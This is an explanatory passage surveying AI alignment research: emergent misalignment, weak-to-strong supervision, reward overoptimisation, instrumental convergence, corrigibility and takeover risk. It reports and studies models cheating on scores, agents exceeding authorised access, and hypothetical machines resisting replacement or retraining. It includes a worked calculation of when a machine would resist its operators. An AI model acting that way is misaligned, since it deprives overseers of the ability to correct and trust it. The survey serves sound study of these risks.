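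Other researchers urge more caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one model but found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the training data. At first, training on a few dozen good examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on bad examples no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and training on bad examples could misalign the model again. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn that vague concepts and weak experimental designs lead researchers to overinterpret such behaviour. Three of them also worked on the study of eight models, which tries to correct some of these faults.

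These experiments don't show that a model has a final goal in Bostrom's sense. A model that recommends a bank robbery in one answer and a savings account in the next isn't pursuing a single aim. The experiments also don't refute moral realism, since a superintelligence might understand moral truths that current models can't.

Some values also seem to go together. Betley and colleagues trained their model only to write insecure code, but its behaviour became worse in many other ways. This would be surprising if goals varied completely independently in language models. It makes careless training riskier, but it might also mean that training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in others.

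### Knowing human values and acting on them

A superintelligence would understand human values very well, because it would need to understand them to predict, persuade and work with people. But it could understand those values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster understands what his victims love and fear. Müller and Cannon's list for the Go program includes the thought that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Any superintelligence would know that stabbing hurts, but whether it would avoid stabbing people depends on its goals.

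Research on emergent misalignment suggests that current models can also contain more information about good behaviour than they act on. Wang and colleagues examined about 2.1 million features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in GPT-4o. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, the most important of which represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original model made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misalignment.

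*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) describes a similar experiment with four open models. Strengthening single features in models that had been behaving well produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Adjusting features could also bring misaligned models back almost to their original rates. Since this adjustment teaches a model nothing new, the misaligned models must still have had most of what they needed to behave well.

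Some models described their own conduct as bad. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A model that uses this label must have some idea of what good behaviour is.

The fine-tuning may still damage some of this knowledge. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that it also weakens a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. When researchers asked a model trained on insecure code to play various characters, its internal activity varied less between characters than the original model's did. If the model has become worse at telling a helpful character from a malicious one, the fine-tuning has reduced its understanding as well as its goodwill.

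Asking a model what a good person would do mainly tests what the model knows. A superintelligence could answer such questions correctly whether it wanted to help people or make paperclips, so evaluators would also need evidence of what it does when it could gain something by doing wrong.

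## Why alignment matters more as capability rises

A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims could do far more damage than a spam filter with the worst aims imaginable, which could do little more than lose people's email. This is the simplest reason writers attach "aligned" to "superintelligence" more insistently than to "AGI". Alignment may also become harder to achieve as systems become more capable.

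In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about alignment in the future. Less than a year later, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, he added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These opinions are consistent if something about alignment changes as models become more capable.

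### People can no longer judge the work

Developers shape chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever people approve of, which matches good work only as long as people can recognise good work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

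Such mistakes would be much harder to notice in a superintelligence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

Since nobody had a superintelligence to supervise, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a small language model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. They trained the student on the teacher's often mistaken answers. They then measured how much of the gap between the two the student had closed:

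Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the student already has much of the ability it needs, so the teacher only has to draw it out. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest teacher and largest student, the figure was about 25%, but rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the teacher's.

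The results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is worrying because RLHF depends on that task. Burns and colleagues also tried using intermediate models between a small teacher and a much larger student, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. That helped with chess puzzles, made little difference to language tasks and did not improve reward modelling.

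Students also learned some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to copy the mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory. It concludes that the student should not train for too long and that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

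Burns and colleagues warn that the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Their student models had been trained on a great deal of text by competent humans, so human-level ability was fairly easy to draw out, but nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman ability. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives this concern some support. It examines hundreds of partly trained models and finds that students surpass their teachers only after enough initial training. A superintelligence would also be very good at predicting what people say, so it might learn to imitate its supervisors' errors more easily than these students did.

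Later experiments extended the method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) applied it to tasks that take many steps, trained students on their teachers' failures as well as their successes, and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the teacher criticises the student's answers instead of supplying its own. This is easier for a weak supervisor, since a reader can sometimes spot a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. However, misleading criticism can still do harm.

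In April 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had spent seven days refining earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The Decoder reports that on other tasks the best method recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in programming, and that it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents cheated in ways its researchers had not anticipated, so people who rely on AI to work out how to supervise AI will have to supervise that work too.

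In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception and flattery. In one experiment, described in Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents had objective tests of whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from work that people can't judge reliably, where an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed.

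Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects the method to "probably break down at some point". He told reporters in October 2026 that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The experiments show that a student model can overcome a weak teacher's mistakes in some areas but not others, though they don't show when RLHF will break down, and nobody yet knows how to predict which areas will be affected.

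### Different goals, similar means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will*, which also proposed the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine that operates a hydroelectric dam can't pursue its goal if someone turns it off or gives it a different one, whether that goal is to generate electricity or to keep fish alive. More computing power would improve its forecasts in either case, and more money would let it buy better turbines or build fish ladders.

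For this to happen, a machine without a survival instinct or hostility only needs to recognize that some things are useful for almost any plan. An aligned machine would recognize this too, since a system with the goal of curing diseases could use laboratories and money. The danger comes from a wrong goal combined with enough ability to act on it.

A machine's ability can determine whether it has reason to resist its operators. Suppose the dam machine's only goal is to generate electricity, and its operators plan to replace it. It expects the dam to produce 60 units if it cooperates, 100 if it resists and succeeds, and none if it resists and fails, because the operators would then close the dam. If its probability of success is p, resisting yields an expected 100p units, so it should resist only when p is above 0.6.

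A weak machine with a 1% chance of successfully resisting its operators would cooperate, because it would have little expected gain from resisting. If engineers made it much more capable and its chance rose to 90%, it would resist, even though its goal had not changed. Its operators could have learned very little about that goal from its long record of cooperation, because a machine that wanted to obey them would have had the same record.

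The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan for results in the world over some length of time. A model whose only goal was to answer the current question correctly would gain little from still being switched on tomorrow. A machine with modest goals may also need few resources, or get more by working with people than against them. MIRI concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. To reach that conclusion, it needs two claims that instrumental convergence doesn't establish, namely that superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and that it is very likely to have the wrong goals.

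### Stronger optimisation against a flawed goal

Developers can't write down everything people value, so they train systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a reward model's score. Choosing answers with higher scores usually improves quality at first, but beyond some point the highest scores go to answers that exploit flaws in the proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues call the result overoptimisation.

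Human judgements are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of a person. Smaller reward models were trained to predict the gold model's preferences and served as proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, the experiments showed exactly where a higher proxy score stopped meaning a better answer.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With a larger n, the proxy has more answers to choose from, so the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. Statisticians measure this change with a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is:

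KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of this divergence and use it as their measure of optimisation. They found that the gold score, R, closely follows a simple formula:

R = d(a − bd)

Here a reflects how much the proxy helps at first and b how quickly its flaws take over. Gao and colleagues estimated both from their data, but round numbers make the pattern easier to see. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

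| Optimisation, d | Answers to choose from, n | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | About 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | About 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 1.2 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2.5 here, and falls back to zero at d = 5. At that point, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 200 billion is no better than the model's first attempt. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

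A better proxy postpones the decline. If b were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at d = 5 and be twice as high. Gao and colleagues found that b falls smoothly as reward models get larger. They chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. The last two rows of the table are well beyond that range.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so the problem persists even without an explicit proxy.

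However, d measures how hard someone optimises, not how intelligent the system is. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found the larger one did not overoptimise more. Its true reward peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between its proxy score and its gold score was about as large. This is direct evidence against the idea that every increase in capability makes the problem worse. They tested only two sizes, though, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can do so.

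*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case that extreme ability does matter, using an example in which catastrophe requires it. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. But if a superintelligent robot tries to maximise the score that an untrained network gives to its camera images, the highest-scoring images may look nothing like the world as we know it, and the robot would be able to rearrange the world to produce them.

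Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions almost any fixed goal that rewards outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that the agent finds the best possible way to maximise that goal. Real systems will fall short of that, and developers can revise a goal that is going wrong if they notice in time and the system lets them.

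Better data allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the improvement over the original model grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling the benefit requires quadrupling log M, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

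The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. The theory behind it assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, but judging one answer usually reveals something about similar ones, so the need for data may grow more slowly in practice. Even so, people are unlikely to keep a proxy accurate under much stronger optimisation just by comparing more answers. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out another source of error, which is that the people comparing answers may prefer ones that only appear to be what they want.

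### A failure that nobody can correct

Engineers usually learn from failures: after an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, describes a failure after which nobody could do this. In his version of the alignment problem, superintelligent agents might become powerful enough to disempower all humans permanently and against their will, and they might be motivated to do so once they could. Extinction is the classic example, but Carlsmith thinks what matters is the permanent loss of power.

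He asks his audience to judge the premises separately. Someone who finds it absurd that AI could take over the world can still ask how confident people would need to be in its motives if it could. Many people reject the premise that AI could take over because the chatbot they use makes silly mistakes. That is a reasonable judgement about the chatbot, but it isn't evidence about whether a system that could take over would choose not to.

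Developers can't safely run the test they most need, which is to give a system a real chance to take over and see what it does. Suppose a system passes 1,000 honesty tests without lying. Statisticians would then be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations, but none of those tests gave it a real chance to take over. Developers could simulate such a chance, but a superintelligence might recognise the simulation. As with the dam machine, developers may get the first reliable evidence of its goal when it is already able to take over.

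Christiano considers the harm from recent incidents very small in scale, but told reporters that similar behaviour from very powerful systems could be irreversible. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an interview in which he also doubted that companies' risk assessments would detect trouble in time. Even if a company did detect it and delayed a release, weak security might allow someone to steal the model. People's ability to correct a failure therefore depends on their institutions as well as on the AI system.

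Developers could learn from smaller failures while correction is still possible, but a short interval between AGI and superintelligence would leave them little time to do so.

### Larger benefits from the same ability

The stakes also rise because a more capable system could do more good. Marklund and colleagues trace both the promise and the danger of superintelligence to its potential to do things people don't know how to do. Developers can't train a system to cure cancer by having it imitate people, because nobody knows how to do it. They can reward the system for the result, but that also rewards any method they failed to rule out.

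Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it is aligned and a loss H if it is not, and the probability that it is aligned is p. Its expected value is pB − (1 − p)H, so each extra percentage point of p is worth (B + H)/100. For a modest system with B = 10 and H = 2, a percentage point is worth 0.12. For a far more capable one with B = 1,000 and H = 5,000, it is worth 60, or 500 times as much, because both the possible benefit and the possible loss are larger.

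If superintelligence offered only small benefits, people could decide not to build it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects highly intelligent machines to speed up scientific progress and economic growth, and Singh reports that he would like individuals to have their own AGI. Anyone who hopes for these things has a reason to want aligned superintelligence rather than none. Limiting capability is another option. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, in their model, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results. A society could aim for much of the benefit with weaker systems while it worked on alignment, if it could determine the right limit and persuade competitors to accept it.

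### Why AGI needs alignment too

All of these mechanisms begin before superintelligence. People already struggle to check long programs written by AI, and overoptimisation appeared in language models from 2022. AGI also has two features that make its alignment important even if it never becomes more capable than a human expert.

Developers can copy an AI system, and every copy has the same flaws, including any copies that check the others' work. If 10,000 copies each made one decision a day, a flaw that led to a bad decision 0.1% of the time would produce ten a day.

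An AGI may also help build its successor, and it could pass on any subtle fault to a system that people find even harder to inspect. Some researchers also see an opportunity in this. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led an alignment team at OpenAI and wrote in 2023 that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They planned to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research. Leike, now at Anthropic, calls it a "much easier" problem to build a model that is as good as his colleagues at this research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If he is right, people may never have to align a superintelligence directly, but the result would depend on whether they had aligned the AGI.

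In several incidents in 2026, AI agents well short of superintelligence went beyond what their operators had authorised. According to 80,000 Hours, which published his lectures, Christiano thinks the intrusion into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, with two main differences: the agents did not see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are very large. The incident is good evidence that agents may exceed their limits in pursuit of a narrow goal, but only weak evidence that they would want to take over.

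AGI and superintelligence differ most clearly in whether people could recover if the system misbehaved. Operators have so far been able to stop agents that misbehaved, investigate what happened and change the training. They could probably still do this with an AGI that had the abilities of one expert, but they might not be able to with a very large number of fast copies.

### Warnings from inside the field

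Christiano gave the most detailed public case for urgency in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. In his scenario, anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

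He attributes the motive largely to training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. This is overoptimisation by a system that can mislead the people who score it, a case the formulas of Gao and colleagues do not cover.

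He expects rapid progress to provide the means. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test based on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now complete around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Over two months, he also raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though with low confidence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything.

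Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they won't, and that the actual chance will therefore be much lower. In September, he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the coin flip assumes the most reckless path and has no three-year limit. He stresses that all such numbers are subjective, because there is no quantitative model and there are no comparable past events to count. He also said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

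Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. His statement is more cautious than Hubinger's or Christiano's. It assumes only that capability is growing faster than the ability to check what systems are doing, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

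Infobae also reports a sceptical observation from the technology site Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to stop at that explanation. The motives of people at AI companies are harder to judge, because a warning may advertise how powerful their products are but also invites regulation and slower development. Their agreement is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't make any of the percentages reliable, since they have read the same arguments and seen much of the same evidence.

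### Whether capability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is also an objection to Carlsmith's first premise. If a system's power depends on the access people give it, developers can make even a very capable system safe by limiting that access.

Suppose a hospital uses a superintelligent adviser that reads patients' records and suggests treatments but can't order drugs, send messages or run programs elsewhere. Doctors decide whether to follow its suggestions, which leaves it with less direct power than a junior nurse. A fault in its aims would do less harm than the same fault in a system that ran the pharmacy, so this kind of restriction reduces how much depends on alignment.

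The restriction is hard to keep in place. If the adviser is nearly always right, the doctors will come to approve its suggestions without much thought, and the hospital will save time and perhaps lives by letting it order the drugs itself. A hospital that refused might fall behind its competitors. Christiano makes a similar point about companies and countries, which would face risks if they held back while others used these systems. So people may hand power to a system because it is capable, without it having to seize any.

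The adviser might also get around the restriction by finding a flaw in the hospital's software or persuading an employee to help. Requiring doctors' approval protects patients only while the doctors can recognise a bad suggestion. Once they can no longer follow the adviser's reasoning, they won't know which treatments to refuse, though they can still refuse them.

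## What "value-aligned" requires and whether it is enough

Doctors who can no longer follow their adviser's reasoning have to rely on its aims, and calling it "aligned" reveals little about them. An aligned adviser might follow the doctors' orders, try to give them what they really want, or do what is best for the patients even if the doctors object. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates these possibilities by asking what an AI should be aligned with, such as a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or values.

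### Four kinds of alignment

An instruction-following system does what its operator tells it to do. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that it shouldn't take instructions too literally. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd therefore proposes a system that does what its operator means and checks before doing anything important. He compares it to a good employee, who won't raise sales of one product by ruining the sales of another, and won't arrange a holiday for the boss without asking, even if the boss badly needs one.

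An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. This definition, from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), covers only the system's motives. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned with her even if she prefers oranges. Learning about her tastes would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Similarly, an intent-aligned superintelligence could make moral mistakes or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano chose a narrow definition because he thought a broader one would include many problems that were much less urgent and needed different methods. He conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something or how to specify what a person wants.

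A corrigible system lets its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) credits Nate Soares and colleagues with the standard definition, in which the agent cooperates despite incentives to resist. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) calls corrigibility an "amoral" target because designers can aim for it without encoding all of human morality. His definition also requires that the agent not try to press its own off switch. Corrigibility in this sense is compatible with almost any goal. Herd notes that Christiano and Max Harms use the word more broadly, for something close to intent alignment.

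A value-aligned system pursues what is good by human values. Gabriel observes that people's intentions may be faulty even when clearly expressed, and that an advanced system will face unforeseen situations for which it has no instructions. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), preferences, like instructions and intentions, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence about people's values, not as the target of alignment. For example, a smoker's purchases suggest that she wants cigarettes, but an AI that looked only at what she bought would miss her wish to quit.

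In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* (2024), Herd attributes part of the disagreement about how hard alignment is to people using one word for several of these targets. He writes that optimists tend to imagine a system that follows instructions, while their critics reply that giving a machine human values would be extremely difficult. Both sides could be right, since they are discussing different targets.

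### An order to poison a town's wells

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant orders a superintelligence to get rid of his toxic waste as cheaply as possible. The cheapest way is to pump it into a disused mine, from which it will seep into a nearby town's wells. The owner knows this and doesn't care, and he intends to retrain the system if it objects.

| System | Response to the order | Response to retraining |
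|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Pumps the waste into the mine, perhaps after checking that he means it | Accepts it if he orders it |
| Intent-aligned | Pumps the waste into the mine, because that is what he wants | Accepts it, because he wants that too |
| Corrigible | Depends on its other goals | Accepts it |
| Value-aligned | Refuses, and perhaps offers a safe method or warns the town | May resist, since retraining would lead to poisoned wells |

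If the owner didn't know about the wells and would be horrified to find out, an intent-aligned system would try to tell him or choose another method. Herd's instruction-following system might discover the misunderstanding when it checked. But neither would protect the town from an owner who understands the consequences. A corrigible system could help if someone else, such as a government inspector, also had the authority to stop it, but corrigibility doesn't determine who has that authority.

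Only the value-aligned system reliably protects the town, and it does so by disobeying. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a similar paradox in which an AI refuses a person's explicit order because it is trying to do what the person actually wants. *Against Coercion* holds that a moral agent has a fundamental duty to pursue the good, whatever anyone commands.

The same willingness to disobey is dangerous if the system's values are slightly wrong. If its makers tried to give it human values but it came to regard any change to the landscape as a serious harm, it might stop the town from building houses. It would also resist retraining, for the same reason that a well-designed system would resist the plant owner.

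Value alignment doesn't strictly rule out corrigibility. A judge may think a higher court is wrong but accept its ruling, because she values the legal system and knows she makes mistakes too. A value-aligned system could accept correction for similar reasons. But those reasons weaken as the system becomes more confident that the people correcting it are mistaken, and a superintelligence would often have good grounds for that confidence.

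Developers already combine several of these targets. According to Herd's later post *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, they train language models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, solve hard problems and predict text. He worries that once such a system can remember its experiences and reason about its own goals, it might settle its conflicting aims in a way that nobody predicted.

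### Obedience first or good values first

Herd thinks the most promising path is to build an AGI that follows instructions and then use it to help achieve value alignment. He argues mainly that people can improve such an AGI even if it follows instructions only approximately. They can tell it to explain its goals truthfully, predict the results of a plan before carrying it out, or shut down while they repair it. A system with approximately human values might also refine its understanding of them, but if its makers built it to act without human control, they might be unable to step in when it went wrong.

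There are also theoretical reasons to choose a simpler target. Nayebi argues that aligning a system with too many objectives faces barriers that even unlimited computing power can't remove, so designers should choose a small set of values. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) adds that human values are hard to encode in advance because they are often tacit, depend on context and change over time.

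Herd's plan depends on a slow enough transition from roughly human to superhuman ability. He expects it to take months or years, which would give people time to question the system and correct it before it could manipulate or overpower them. He concedes that a much faster transition might make the plan unworkable. Even with a slow transition, he thinks pausing AI development would probably be wiser, but he doubts that the people in charge will do so.

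Obedience is also harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose a system's only goal is to complete its latest instruction, and there is a 10% chance that its operator will change his mind before it finishes. The system can expect to complete the task 90% of the time if it keeps accepting his messages, and almost every time if it blocks them, so it has a reason to block them. Its developers could instead make following the next instruction its main goal, but then it would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Herd suggests ranking the system's goals. It would shut down if told to, otherwise stay open to new instructions, and carry out the latest instruction only if this didn't conflict with the first two goals. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", though current models can already rank several goals fairly well.

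Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only final goal. A machine with another goal, such as the dam machine, may have a reason to resist shutdown, but one whose only goal is to remain under its operators' control has no such reason. Developers would still have to train a system that really had this goal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* says it is an open question whether corrigibility is achievable in a system capable enough to resist it.

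An obedient system might also obey the wrong person. When Herd wrote his later post, skilled users could still get every leading language model to ignore its restrictions. Training models to obey more consistently could make this worse if they also obeyed people who had no right to instruct them.

A commenter on the post argued that developers will need value alignment sooner than Herd thinks. As AI becomes more capable, people will be able to use it to harm others in more complicated ways, and no list of forbidden actions will cover them all. The plant owner, for instance, could split his plan into a dozen orders that each look harmless. To recognise the problem, the system would have to consider how the whole plan affected other people and understand human values well enough to weigh those effects.

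*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) recommends value alignment because humans may become unable to supervise a superintelligence, and a system that understood human values and empathised with people would then be safer than one that merely obeyed external rules. An instruction-following system is only as safe as its instructions, and people can't give good instructions about plans they don't understand.

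Obedience is therefore most useful while people can still recognise a bad result. After that, they depend more on the system having good values. The hardest part may be the transition, because operators would have to decide when to give up some of their control while relying on advice from a system they were increasingly unable to check. Some would never want to give it up. As Herd points out, people prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, so those who run AI projects are likely to prefer a system that obeys them.

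### Coherent extrapolated volition

Developers who aimed for value alignment would also have to decide whose values to use. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, and act on the wishes they would then share.

To explain the difference between a decision and a volition, he imagined a man who wants a diamond and chooses one of two boxes because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in the other box. Giving the man the box he chose would respect his decision, but giving him the other one would fulfil his volition.

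Here is how the procedure might work in a village of 100 people who disagree about whether to drain a marsh.

| Step | What changes | Drain | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with people's current wishes | Nothing yet | 60 | 40 |
| Suppose they knew more | 30 learn that a dirty well, not the marsh, causes their fevers | 30 | 70 |
| Suppose they thought faster and were more the people they wished to be | 10 who wanted to spite the local fishermen give up the grudge, as they wish they could | 20 | 80 |
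| Suppose they had "grown up farther together" | 5 come to enjoy the marsh through longer contact with neighbours who love it | 15 | 85 |

The AI would then look for agreement, but it wouldn't simply count votes. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strongly people would hold their extrapolated wishes, how confidently it could predict them and whether each person's wishes were consistent. He also wanted it to require more agreement to impose something than to prevent it. In this village, it would probably leave the marsh alone.

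Some disagreements might remain however much people learned and reflected. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AI could then look for principles both sides share. Villagers who would never agree about the marsh might still agree on a fair way to decide. The AI would only have to solve enough of the problems in human life to avoid a catastrophic result.

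Yudkowsky and Soares would include every living person in the extrapolation. They consider this an obvious default on which people with different interests could agree, but don't claim it is ideal. Others, such as animals, would count because many living people care about them. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) emphasises that people in the resulting world need not all agree. With enough resources, a value-aligned AI could let groups with different values live side by side. That might settle a dispute over housing or money, but it wouldn't help two groups that both wanted to control the same holy site.

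The procedure has serious difficulties. People's wishes might not converge, or might converge on something people today would find repugnant. The order in which someone learns facts and meets other people could also change what they end up wanting. The villagers who wanted to drain the marsh might reasonably object that imaginary versions of themselves had overruled them.

An alternative is to rely on agreements that people actually make. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* concludes that people need to choose principles for AI collectively to prevent some groups from imposing their views on everyone else. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* similarly recommends values that a society has chosen democratically, because these have broad support. Actual decisions are much easier to verify than extrapolated ones, but a majority can vote to mistreat a minority. CEV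 might correct the ignorance or spite behind such a vote, but nobody knows how to carry it out.

### Whether the question is premature

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly regard the choice of values as a distraction. They argue that nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal, so it doesn't yet matter which goal would be best. They call the choice "a problem that, frankly, we would love to have". People who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that a machine shouldn't kill everyone.

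Yudkowsky and Soares also think the debate encourages a race. If governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will decide what it does, each has a reason to hurry. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", because its makers wouldn't control it. They advise leaders to decide whether to rush ahead at all before considering how to use a safe superintelligence.

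This is a good argument for keeping the choice of values out of negotiations to stop a race. It is less convincing as a reason to stop working on which values to choose, because it assumes that developers will remain unable to give AI reliable goals. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that training can change a model's behaviour in ways developers neither intend nor fully understand, but also that developers can influence that behaviour a great deal. If Herd is right that approximate obedience is achievable, a company could build a superintelligence that served its owners before anyone had agreed on a better arrangement. Fair institutions take years to create, and people would have little power to insist on them once someone else controlled such a system.

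### Safe, personal, humanist or non-agentic

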